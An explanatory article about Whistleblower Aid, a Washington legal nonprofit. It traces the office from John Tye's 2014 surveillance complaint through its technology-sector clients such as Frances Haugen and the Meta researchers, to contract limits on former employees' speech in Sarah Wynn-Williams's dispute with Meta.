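# Whistleblower Aid: John Tye's legal nonprofit and its support for technology and AI whistleblowers

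## John Tye, Whistleblower Aid and the idea of lawful disclosure

Whistleblower Aid is a nonprofit law office in Washington, D.C., that gives free legal help to whistleblowers, meaning insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. John Tye, a former State Department official, and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has spent decades on cases involving classified information, founded it in September 2017 to serve federal employees, contractors and members of the armed forces. Its clients now also come from technology companies. The best known is Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021. The office also offers help to people who work in AI.

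The founders built Whistleblower Aid around lawful disclosure, which means passing on information through channels the law permits, such as an inspector general (the internal watchdog of a federal agency), a regulator or Congress. A leak releases restricted information outside those channels. "Whistleblowing is not the same as leaking," Tye said at the launch, according to Federal News Network's *New whistleblower non-profit looks to raise protections, lower barriers to legal resources*. He compared the two to overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, since a person can do either one or both. Three years earlier, he had tried to blow the whistle without leaking.

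### Tye's disclosure of 2014

From January 2011 to April 2014, Tye headed the internet freedom section of the State Department's human rights bureau and held a top-secret clearance. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. Tye was one of the officials who had to draft the department's response, and he prepared by attending two classified NSA briefings, in autumn 2013 and February 2014. There he learned the scope of Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981.

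The NSA's public page *Executive Order 12333* describes the order as the agency's foundational authority for collecting foreign signals intelligence. The order applies mainly to foreigners' communications outside the United States. The agency acknowledges that it may also collect the messages of people inside the country who communicate with someone abroad, which it calls "incidental" collection. In Ars Technica's *The Executive Order That Led To Mass Spying As Told By NSA Alumni*, Tye complained that "the volume of incidental collection on US persons is unconstitutional." He did not accuse the NSA of using the order to target Americans.

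Tye's argument depends on where data travels. Most coverage of Snowden's leak dealt with Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the legal basis for a programme that gathered metadata on Americans' phone calls, recording who called whom and when. Executive Order 12333 also lets the NSA collect the contents of messages without a warrant, as long as it collects them abroad. But an email between two people in Ohio may cross a foreign cable or sit on a foreign server, because large internet companies store data around the world. Tye reasoned that incidental collection could therefore reach anyone who used Gmail, Yahoo or Dropbox. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *12333*, he added that neither Congress nor any court had ever subjected the order to meaningful oversight. According to EPIC's *Executive Order 12333*, Senator Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had conceded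 in August 2013 that her committee received fewer official reports on surveillance under the order than on other programmes.

On January 17, 2014, President Obama gave a speech on surveillance reform that did not mention the order. Tye then began raising his objections inside the State Department, and before he left in April he filed a complaint with its inspector general. He argued that the collection and storage of data under the order violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He also took the complaint to the NSA's inspector general and met with staff of the House and Senate intelligence committees. The House committee replied by letter that it had reviewed his allegations and taken the action it deemed appropriate, which left unclear whether it had done anything.

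He went public only after this. He wrote an article for *The Washington Post* and submitted the text to the State Department and the NSA, which both cleared it without changes. It ran on July 18, 2014. *Meet Executive Order 12333* (Tye, 2014) argued that Americans should worry more about the order than about Section 215, a claim Tye based "in part on classified facts that I am prohibited by law from publishing." He was just as careful on the phone. He kept VICE News waiting about 15 minutes while he found a former colleague to listen in as a witness. With his lawyer on the line, he told Farivar for the Ars Technica profile *Meet John Tye* that anyone who thought they heard him describe classified activities had misheard.

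Alexander Joel, the civil liberties officer for the Director of National Intelligence, replied to Tye in August that the order forbids the direct targeting of Americans. He added that rules approved by the Attorney General limit how agencies use the data and generally bar them from keeping it for more than five years. Tye responded that this missed the point, since he was asking whose data the NSA collected and stored.

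### Does a disclosure within the rules achieve less?

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, doubted that a disclosure made inside the classification rules would have the impact of a leak. Journalists can check a leaked document, print it and build further stories on it, whereas readers of Tye's article had to take his word. Mark Jaycox of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the disclosure would still help to advance reform. Ben Wizner, Snowden's lead attorney, called Tye's actions "entirely admirable" and pointed out that nobody can expect every whistleblower to take the personal risks that Snowden took, though this does not rebut Cate's doubt about impact.

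Later events mostly fit Cate's prediction. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 in 2015, two years after the leak. Executive Order 12333 stayed in force, and in 2020 Jaycox published a long study of it. *On Executive Order 12333* (Schneier, 2020) reprints the study's abstract, which describes "permissive targeting standards" that still allow the NSA to collect many American communications of little or no intelligence value. The comparison is imperfect, though. Section 215 was due to expire in 2015, which forced Congress to vote on it, while the order has no expiry date. Snowden's documents also covered collection under the order, so his leak did not end the order either. The two disclosures were also linked. Zaid, Tye's lawyer and a critic of Snowden, acknowledged that the leak had probably made it easier for Tye to come forward.

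A second worry about lawful routes is retaliation, which is punishment for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. In Washingtonian's *This Former Whistleblower Is Offering Free Legal Help to Officials*, Tye lists subtler forms: a manager can revoke a security clearance, move the employee to another office or put them on administrative leave. A protected disclosure is a report for which a particular law forbids the employer to retaliate. Not every lawful disclosure is protected, so an employee can follow every rule and still have little legal protection.

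The usual example is Thomas Drake, an NSA official who raised civil liberties violations through the proper channels and suffered for it, as The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing* (2016) recounts. John Crane, an assistant inspector general at the Pentagon whose job was to protect people like Drake, later blew the whistle on the failure of that process. The Intercept saw this as vindicating Snowden, who knew of Drake's treatment when he chose to leak.

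Part of the danger comes from gaps in the law. The main statute that protects federal whistleblowers excludes employees of the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, according to *The Whistleblower Project* by the Society of Professional Journalists. A separate act lets intelligence employees report an "urgent concern", even a classified one, to an inspector general and eventually to the congressional intelligence committees. The Government Accountability Project, an older whistleblower organisation, describes their rights as a "legal patchwork". Tye worked for the State Department and already had a new job at Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, when his article appeared, so his case tested these protections less than Drake's did.

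### The founding and the rule on classified material

Looking back on 2014, Tye thought he had been lucky. He was a lawyer, he knew people at the American Civil Liberties Union, and he had the $13,000 his legal representation cost. Early in 2017 he proposed a free service to Zaid, who agreed at once. They launched on September 18 and advertised with posters on the Washington Metro, billboard trucks circling government agencies, and thousands of free whistles. In Government Executive's *New Whistleblower Group Offers Legal Alternative to Leaking* (2017), Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, welcomed the new group because existing ones could not take every case, but he added that it would "have to prove that they're trustworthy and effective."

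The founders' strictest rule was that nobody should send them classified information. They promised never to help a client leak it, and they adapted SecureDrop, the anonymous messaging system clients use to contact them, to filter out classified documents. The lawyers instead advise clients on how to take classified information to investigators with the right clearances. The rule protects clients from prosecution, but it also means the lawyers may have to argue a case without access to its central facts.

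A recent complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, shows both the method and its weakness. According to Whistleblower Aid (2026), its client filed a one-page "urgent concern" with the inspector general for the intelligence agencies in mid-April 2025. The client left out the most restricted material, not knowing who would have access to the page. On May 9 Gabbard placed one of her top advisers inside the inspector general's office. The complaint did not reach the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence, until February 2, 2026. A letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026) dates the complaint to May 2025 and puts the delay at more than nine months. Associated Press' *Attorney says Tulsi Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026) reported that Gabbard's office denied holding it up and told reporters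 that the inspector general's staff had judged it not credible. Whatever its merits, the complaint went through the route Congress had created and stayed within the executive branch for most of a year.

### Services, fees and finances

A prospective client begins with an anonymous message. Whistleblower Aid tells people to use a personal laptop on a Wi-Fi network not linked to them or their employer, install the Tor browser, which hides a user's internet address, and write through SecureDrop. It advises anyone who suspects their computer is compromised to buy a cheap one with cash. If the lawyers turn a case down, they usually reply within two weeks, and they delete the messages 30 days later. If they accept it, the client must prove their identity and both sides must sign a retainer before representation begins. The first message should allege waste, fraud, abuse or illegality. This condition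 matters for AI lab employees whose warnings may not involve a broken law.

The legal work includes complaints to inspectors general, meetings with members of Congress and their staff, and lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf to recover money lost to fraud. In 2017 Tye said he also wanted to offer media coaching, help with finding a new job, introductions to therapists and up to six months of rent or mortgage payments for clients who lost their jobs. According to *Whistleblower Aid*, a profile by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the nonprofit now provides security advice, media support and psychosocial support in-house, but no financial support.

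Clients pay no fees, except that the office takes a small share of any award from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, according to the same profile. The SEC pays whistleblowers part of the penalties that their information helps it collect, but these awards are uncertain and can take years to arrive. Foundations and small donors pay most of the office's costs. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, gave $150,000 in 2020.

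The organisation files its taxes under the legal name Values United. For 2024 it reported revenue of $1,362,547 and expenses of $2,141,858, a deficit of about $780,000. One year's deficit does not necessarily mean financial trouble, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year it is promised and spend it later. Still, an organisation of this size could not sustain such deficits for long without new donors or reserves, and one large case can use much of a year's budget.

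### Who runs it

Tye was Whistleblower Aid's executive director at its launch. By 2021, when The Markup interviewed him about Haugen, he was "founder and chief disclosure officer". In mid-2026 the organization's *Board Member* page listed him as one of several directors, alongside Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, and Joan Donovan, who studies online extremism at Boston University.

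Whistleblower Aid's chief executive is Libby Liu, who took the post in April 2021. She had been president of Radio Free Asia, the US-funded broadcaster, for 14 years, where she led the creation of the Open Technology Fund, which has paid for the development of Tor and the encrypted messaging app Signal. She filed a whistleblower complaint herself in 2020, after the head of the agency that oversaw the fund dismissed her.

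Andrew Bakaj, a former intelligence officer, is chief legal counsel and signed the organisation's letters to Gabbard in February 2026. He and Zaid represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment, according to Just Security's *Andrew P. Bakaj*. Just Security's *Mark Zaid*, also from 2026, still lists Zaid as founding legal partner. Naomi Seligman joined as vice president of external affairs and is now chief strategy officer, as listed on the Skoll Foundation's *Naomi Seligman* page. She previously helped launch Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media.

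### The dispute over nonpartisanship

Conservative critics pointed to careers like Seligman's from the start. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Nonpartisan' Group Offering Help to D.C. Whistleblowers Connected to Progressives* reported in 2017 that Tye had worked for the Southern Poverty Law Center and Avaaz, both of which it called liberal, and that Zaid had given more than $3,400 to his local Democratic Party. InfluenceWatch's *Whistleblower Aid* also lists Tye's $2,700 donation to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Zaid replied that his payments were winning bids at charity-style auctions, that he had also represented right-leaning organisations, and that the group was "completely a nonpartisan, apolitical organization" that would expose either party. He acknowledged in the same interview that it "arose out of concerns emanating from the Trump administration."

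The recent government cases all concern that president's second term. Daniel Berulis, an employee of the National Labor Relations Board, declared in April 2025 that staff of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had enabled the removal of potentially sensitive data from the agency. Bakaj discussed this allegation in *Andrew Bakaj on Whistleblowing and DOGE’s Activities at the NLRB* (Frazier, Bakaj and Patja, 2025). In January 2026 Whistleblower Aid announced that two anonymous clients had disclosed a policy encouraging immigration agents to enter homes without warrants, and that two civil rights lawyers from the housing department would testify to the Senate about retaliation.

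This list is weaker evidence of political bias than it seems, because people who report on the federal government report on whoever is running it. Tye's own complaint was about surveillance under Obama. In 2023 Whistleblower Aid also celebrated a $1.8 million settlement in a sexual harassment lawsuit as a vindication for former aides to Eric Garcetti, the Democratic ex-mayor of Los Angeles. The organisation's advocacy gives critics better evidence, because there it chooses its targets without depending on a client's complaint. In the winter of 2025–26 it warned against a Supreme Court ruling that would widen the president's power over independent agencies, and it joined a campaign to tell troops their rights if they received "illegal orders". The staff's political sympathies are clear, but neither the Free Beacon's donation records nor the list of cases establishes that the office turns away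 clients because of the party they would embarrass.

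## Representing a technology whistleblower: Frances Haugen and later clients

Whistleblower Aid was still very small when Frances Haugen, its best-known client, approached Tye in spring 2021. In 2019 Tye and the lawyer Kyle Gardiner were its only full-time employees, and Tye had worked unpaid since 2017, according to Stiffman of *The Chronicle of Philanthropy*. Haugen, a data scientist and product manager at Facebook, wanted legal protection and a way to release tens of thousands of pages of the company's internal documents.

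### From the first call to the Senate

Haugen sent her first encrypted text to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter on December 3, 2020, according to the newspaper's own account, which the Ron Paul Institute quotes in a hostile commentary. A mutual colleague put her in touch with Tye the following spring, shortly after she downloaded thousands of files, and they talked for about 20 minutes on Signal. She kept collecting material until she lost access to Facebook's systems, and she left the company in May.

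Tye first advised Haugen to file with the SEC, but she hesitated because she did not want to treat Facebook as an adversary. In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), Tye recalled telling her that a filing would trigger the protections of the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts, which forbid companies to retaliate against people who report securities violations, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act on her information. A successful case would also entitle her to an award of 10% to 30% of what the SEC recovered.

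Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints that called her only "our anonymous client". Congress also received documents, redacted by a team that Whistleblower Aid had assembled for the purpose. The Information reported that the nonprofit also managed the media release, helped to organise the Senate hearing and flew Haugen to Washington.

The *Journal* began publishing its Facebook Files series on September 13, 2021. Haugen at first wanted to stay anonymous, but Tye warned her that she could not do so completely if she wanted a public voice on policy. She revealed her identity on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on October 3. In her opening statement to the Senate Commerce Committee two days later, she said that Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer but "have put their immense profits before people" (reproduced in Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures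 with SEC*). From late October, almost 20 news outlets published coordinated stories based on her documents.

Haugen's case falls where Tye's two circles overlap. Her filings with the SEC and Congress were lawful disclosures. Federal law bars employers from blocking such communications, and Tye said that her confidentiality agreement with Facebook acknowledged this. He cited no similar right to give company documents to a newspaper. He was also not certain that the ban on retaliation covered former employees, though he expected courts to rule that it did because they had done so under comparable laws. He feared that Facebook would bring a frivolous but ruinous lawsuit. Facebook had not sued by the time of the Senate hearing, so no court had ruled on either question in her case.

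A whistleblower who goes to the press first can also lose the reward. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*, a federal appeals court in September 2026 upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He gave the agency the same information only when its investigation was well under way.

### Why the complaints were about investors

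Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, meaning those likely to influence a decision to trade shares or vote them, but it does not forbid running a product that harms users. Haugen's lawyers therefore looked for places where Facebook's public statements contradicted its own research. Companies have no general duty to publish every material fact, and omitting one is usually a violation only when it makes something they did say misleading. Tye's statement to CBS that a public company may not lie to its investors "or even withhold material information" is therefore too broad about withholding.

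In the complaint about teenagers, for example, Haugen's lawyers compared congressional testimony by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with the company's internal research. Zuckerberg testified in March 2021 that he did not believe the company's platform harmed children. In the internal research, which CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes, 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17% said it made eating problems worse. Another internal finding read, "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls."

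The lawyers then had to explain why investors would care. According to Just Security, they gave three reasons: parents and teenagers who learned the truth might leave, which would reduce advertising revenue; some shareholders would refuse to own the company's stock on ethical grounds; and regulators might impose stricter rules.

Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue said the app made things better. Both sets of figures can be true, since an app can make life worse for 17% of girls and better for a larger group. The reply is a decent answer to the charge that Instagram is bad for girls overall, but a weaker one to the charge that Zuckerberg's denial misled people. His wording may have given the company a better defence, because he had stated a belief, which is harder to prove false than a number.

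Two former SEC officials disagreed about how far the theory would go. Marc Fagel, a former head of the agency's San Francisco office, thought the publicity would put the SEC under pressure "to bring some sort of case". David Rosenfeld, a former enforcement official, said in Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower's Claims Test SEC's Reach* that the SEC had not traditionally looked at this kind of thing. But the agency had already brought a disclosure case that began with harm to users. In 2019, Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose the misuse of user data by the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica.

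Rosenfeld saw more promise in the complaint about user numbers. Facebook sold some advertisements with a guaranteed reach, but many people have more than one account. Its staff considered an example in which an advertiser targets a million accounts with a 90% guarantee. Facebook delivers the advertisement to 900,000 accounts, but only 800,000 people see it. An employee asked whether this broke the contract. Such a discrepancy affects revenue directly, so nobody has to predict how parents or regulators will react.

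The hate speech complaint was weaker than it looked. The lawyers contrasted Facebook's claim that it proactively removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified with internal estimates that it removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech on the site. Both figures could be true because they are percentages of different totals. The lawyers could still argue that Facebook misled investors by quoting only the higher one.

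Others had already filed SEC complaints against Facebook, although The Markup called the legal strategy novel. The National Whistleblower Center, a separate organisation, says that since 2017 it has helped anonymous whistleblowers file complaints alleging that Facebook profited from trafficking, terrorist financing and drug sales. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2026 that a former Google employee had also complained to the SEC, alleging that the company breached its own published AI principles by helping an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage. Whistleblower Aid is not known to have been involved in that case.

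### What it cost

By October 9, 2021, Whistleblower Aid had spent "well over a quarter million dollars" on Haugen, according to Tye. It hired three law firms, a public relations firm and temporary staff to redact documents, and paid for security, media coaching, computer hardware and travel. The Omidyar Network's $150,000 grant in 2020 came before Haugen's first call, so it cannot have been a payment for her case. It would have covered less than 60% of that spending.

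Tye said that charities can usually ask donors to pay for next year's project, but Whistleblower Aid cannot discuss a case until it becomes public, and by then it has done most of the work and spent most of the money. It opened a GoFundMe appeal only after Haugen's story was public. If she had withdrawn in August, the office would have had large bills and no public case to show donors.

The office's only fee comes from SEC awards, so it earns nothing from a case the SEC does not pursue, and its lawyers have a financial reason to recommend the SEC over other agencies. In Haugen's case, the protection against retaliation was reason enough to choose the SEC.

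### Facebook's answer and the managed release

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, rejected the *Journal*'s reporting in a blog post on September 18. In late October, Zuckerberg attacked the media coverage and said Facebook had "an open culture" that encouraged research into its own work, according to CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg Blasts Media Amid Damning Facebook Revelations* (2021). Lena Pietsch, the company's policy spokesperson, said that if any research had found an exact solution to these problems, industry and governments would have solved them long ago. Her statement answers the accusation that Facebook failed to fix the problems but does not address whether the company had described them honestly.

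The way the documents came out was easier to criticise. One newspaper published stories from them for weeks before a larger group of news outlets did, and Haugen's advisers planned the interview and the hearing around its series. Just Security pointed out at the time that the documents underlying the complaints were not public. Readers therefore could not check the quotations in context. Tye replied that the preparation kept Haugen safe and the disclosure lawful. The SEC and Congress also had documents to work from, and Facebook could publish its own research at any time. In late September it released two of the research presentations with its own annotations.

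### What followed Haugen's disclosures

The hearing resulted from her disclosure, but legislation is harder to credit to her. A House bill on social media algorithms came out on October 14, nine days after she testified, and did not become law. AIWI says Whistleblower Aid's expertise informed the Kids Online Safety Act, but this is an assertion in a directory profile. In September 2025, almost four years after Haugen's testimony, two senators were still urging Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act.

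In 2021, the SEC declined to confirm that it was investigating. It appears never to have announced a case based on Haugen's complaints against Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October. Whistleblower Aid filed two more complaints in February 2022, alleging that Meta had misled investors about its work against climate and covid-19 misinformation. Legal experts called these complaints "creative" in The Washington Post's *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Misled Investors About Climate*.

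The value of an SEC complaint also depends on how active the agency is. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a March briefing by the law firm Debevoise, described reduced enforcement and lower awards. But by the end of the SEC's financial year in September, awards had more than doubled from the year before, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

Private investors sued on this theory. In a November 2021 complaint, the shareholder law firm Kessler Topaz (2021) said the truth emerged with the first *Journal* article and named Haugen as the source of the documents.

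Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín later let the investors' main claims about teenagers proceed. She found they had sufficiently alleged that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, misled the public by calling the research findings "bi-directional", meaning the app had both good and bad effects. But she dismissed the claims about misinformation, for which the press disclosures had supplied too little evidence. According to Courthouse News' *Meta must face claims that it misled the public*, the investors relied on newspaper quotations from internal reports and could not say who had written the reports or what else was in them. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not establish that Meta had deceived anyone.

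### Zatko and Choe

AIWI estimates that about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases now involve technology. In 2022, Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had been Twitter's head of security, alleged that the company had serious failures in security and privacy. Whistleblower Aid and the law firm Katz Banks Kumin took his disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and committees of Congress. Twitter had operated since 2011 under an FTC order to protect users' data, so poor security could itself break a legal obligation, and the FTC filing did not have to rest on claims about investors.

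Zatko testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2022. His disclosures also affected the dispute over Elon Musk's attempt to abandon his purchase of Twitter. On the day the story broke, Fortune reported that Musk's lawyers were already pursuing Zatko's claims. Musk completed the purchase that October at the agreed price. The disclosures do not appear to have led to any penalty against Twitter.

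Joohn Choe, a contractor Facebook had hired to research extremism, relied on sanctions law. His filing of December 3, 2021 concerned the Belarusian government's use of Facebook and Instagram. A second, on February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, concerned pro-Russian activists. He alleged that Meta had let people under US sanctions spread propaganda, recruit fighters and raise money. His legal theory was simpler than Haugen's because the conduct itself was the alleged offence. Tye said it wasn't "even a close call". Whistleblower Aid called on the Treasury's sanctions office and the Justice Department to act immediately. It says the disclosures led to a *Washington Post* investigation, but they apparently led to no enforcement and got no further than Haugen's.

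### The Meta researchers of 2025

On May 14, 2025, six current and former Meta researchers, all clients of Whistleblower Aid, sent Congress a disclosure about children's safety in virtual reality. They also filed with the SEC and the FTC. The researchers alleged that Meta had deleted or altered research showing that children, some of them 10 or younger, encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence. When one researcher was uneasy about instructions to avoid collecting such evidence, a manager told them to "swallow that ick", according to Whistleblower Aid (2025). The allegations became public on September 8, and two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day.

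The researchers also alleged that Meta brought in lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive research after the 2021 congressional scrutiny that followed Haugen's disclosure, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). If they are right, her case had the perverse effect of restricting research. A company that faces lawsuits over the gap between its research and its public statements can stop doing the research instead of making the statements more honest.

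Meta's spokesperson Dani Lever said the researchers' examples were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." Sattizahn (2025) answered that the six had provided sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, drawn from work across Meta's products over nearly a decade.

Two of the four who stayed anonymous have since lost their jobs. Meta told Joshua DeFriez in January 2026 that it was dismissing him, and it dismissed William Sevedge in May. Their lawyers, from Whistleblower Aid and Katz Banks Kumin, called this retaliation in a letter published with Grassley (2026). They wrote that both men had excellent reviews and that each was the only person on his team to lose his job. They also argued that Meta could have identified the men from details in their published declarations, records of who had opened which files, and watermarks unique to each employee, though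 this does not show that it did. Meta had told DeFriez that a reorganisation eliminated his role. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, gave the company until August 5 to respond.

Haugen had left Facebook before she went public, but DeFriez and Sevedge stayed, and their anonymity may not have lasted a year. For other clients, this may be the most worrying part of the record.

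### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

Sattizahn, a Whistleblower Aid client, also testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. When Meta's lawyers cross-examined him in February 2026, they tried to make him confirm the identities of DeFriez and Sevedge. In March the jury found that Meta had deceived consumers about the safety of its platforms and put children at risk, and it awarded New Mexico $375 million, according to the lawyers' letter published with Grassley. Nobody can tell how much weight the jurors gave Sattizahn's testimony.

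In August, during a federal trial in California, Meta agreed to pay a larger sum, up to $17.1 billion, and to change Facebook and Instagram to settle states' claims that it had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. A judge approved the deal on August 26. Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) puts the number of states in the settlement at 47, while Law360 puts it at 29.

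The states' central accusation closely resembles Haugen's complaint about teenagers. A group of attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, two months after the *Journal* published the research, and her disclosure very likely helped prompt the investigation. But the states spent years gathering their own evidence, and they sued under consumer protection and children's privacy laws, which let them pursue the harm to users without having to show that it mattered to shareholders.

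## Agreements that stop former employees from speaking

Haugen's lawyers feared that Facebook would sue her over the documents she had copied. Even a former employee who copies nothing can face a legal claim for criticising the company, because of a contract they signed when they joined or left. News stories tend to call all such contracts "NDAs", which makes it hard to tell three kinds of term apart.

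Suppose a former employee of an AI lab says, truthfully, "The company cut its safety tests short to meet a launch date." A non-disclosure agreement forbids people to reveal confidential information, so it blocks this statement only while the shortened tests are secret. Once a newspaper reports them, the employee can usually repeat the statement. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it is true and already public, so the employee would have to keep quiet even after the newspaper report. An arbitration clause sends any dispute about the statement to a private arbitrator, but does not itself forbid the statement. The hearings are usually closed, and courts can overturn the arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds.

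A non-disparagement clause also gives a company a much easier case than defamation law does. Truth is a complete defence to defamation, but under the clause the company only has to show that the employee promised not to criticise it and then broke that promise.

### Reports that a contract cannot block

No contract can lawfully stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. The agency's Rule 21F-17 forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with its staff about such a violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording alone can break the rule. In 2015 the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although the agency knew of no employee the statement had stopped from reporting.

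A contract can also discourage reports by taking away the financial reward. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, signed a severance agreement that said she could not "recover any monetary benefit" from a claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. In *Complaint* (2026), her lawsuit against Meta, Wynn-Williams argues that this term breaks Rule 21F-17 because the prospect of an award helps persuade people to take the risk of reporting. Senator Grassley raised the same concern in April 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley to Zuckerberg*. The SEC has fined other companies since 2016 over agreements that waive whistleblower awards.

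Tye told CBS on October 3, 2021, in discussing Haugen's case, that under the Dodd-Frank Act "no company can prohibit its employees from communicating with the SEC". This remark concerned a regulator and is not a position on non-disparagement clauses or speaking to journalists. Whistleblower Aid's letter of July 1, 2026, about the two dismissed Meta researchers, which Grassley published, does not set out a position on these either. In it, the organisation and its co-counsel accused Meta of a "longstanding campaign to discredit and malign whistleblowers as 'leakers'", but they were objecting to surveillance and dismissals and did not discuss exit agreements.

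Other laws protect particular kinds of speech. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, voids terms in separation agreements that forbid people to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who discuss their working conditions, sometimes even with the press, but it excludes supervisors. That exclusion explains why Wynn-Williams, a former director, repeatedly insists in her lawsuit that she could not hire staff or approve budgets on her own judgement.

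None of these laws gives a former employee a general right to criticise a company in a newspaper or a book. Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to people who can investigate and keep a secret, while a book also reaches competitors. The First Amendment restrains the government, and a private company can ordinarily enforce promises people made about their speech. The employee in the example could tell the SEC about the shortened tests if the company had misled investors about them. If the company had broken no law, a non-disparagement clause could well stop the employee from telling the press the same thing.

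### Wynn-Williams and Meta

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, joined Facebook in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. The company fired her on August 24, 2017. By her account, she was gathering evidence at the time that her manager, Joel Kaplan, had sexually harassed her. Facebook had told her in July that its investigation had found no misconduct by Kaplan. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone later said the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that the investigation had found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

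Two weeks after the dismissal, she signed the severance agreement. She promised to take disputes to arbitration and not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about the company, its executives, its products or her departure. The company also promised not to disparage her. Meta says she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

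She says she had no reasonable alternative to signing. She was still recovering from a nearly fatal childbirth and needed the health insurance. She had also spent more than $329,000 of her own money on work expenses, including hotel rooms for Zuckerberg, and says she could be reimbursed only if she signed. According to her lawsuit, the company then repaid about $18,000.

In April 2024 she sent the SEC a 78-page report on Facebook's dealings with China and other matters. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on March 11, 2025. It describes harassment by executives, the company's efforts to win over the Chinese government and its targeting of teenagers with advertisements when they felt worthless or anxious.

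Meta first wrote to the publisher, Macmillan, on March 6, warning that the book might contain false statements. By Wynn-Williams's account, the letter did not mention her severance agreement. A day later, Meta asked for emergency arbitration under that agreement. The hearing took place on publication day without her. She says Meta had sent the notice to a defunct email address, although it had a working address for her and used it to send her the result.

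On March 12 the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled that Meta had "established a likelihood of success on the merits" of its contract claim, KQED reported. He ordered Wynn-Williams to stop disparaging Meta, whether or not she believed her statements were true, and to stop promoting the book. She also had to retract her earlier criticism as far as she could, according to The Washington Times (2025).

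Gowen had no power over Macmillan, which had not signed the agreement. The publisher told Fortune (2025) that it would keep promoting the book and that the order "makes no reference to the claims" in it. *Careless People* reached the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list while the order kept its author quiet.

The threat to Wynn-Williams is mostly financial. In the arbitration, Meta seeks $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, so 16 breaches would cost her more than the $780,000 she received for signing. Meta also seeks other damages and a share of her book income.

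On March 31, 2025, Gowen refused to lift the order. He suggested that it also barred her from informal discussions with American and European legislators, who might repeat the book's claims in public. On April 9, she testified to a Senate subcommittee. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025), she said Meta had offered China censorship tools and helped it compete in AI, which the company called false. Meta declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek penalties over the testimony.

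She continued to speak in public on subjects such as AI and digital warfare, and says she never mentioned Meta or the book. Meta sent people to watch and photograph these events. In March 2026 it asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order, arguing that she was promoting the book because organisers or other guests had referred to it. In April the arbitrator now in charge of the case told her that appearing anywhere would probably violate the order if she should know that her presence there was likely to encourage sales. Her lawyer pointed out that airports and grocery stores also sell the book.

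At the Hay Festival in Wales on May 31, 2026, Wynn-Williams joined a panel with the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and the academic Tim Wu. "I sat in silence on stage for the entire hour-long event," she said in a sworn declaration, quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court* (2026). Although the festival had agreed not to sell her book, Meta asked for further penalties, arguing that the other panellists were critics of the company and that the controversy had increased sales. Most of this account comes from her own court papers, but the order is public, and its wording alone is broad enough to make a cautious person turn down invitations.

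### The lawsuit of June 2026

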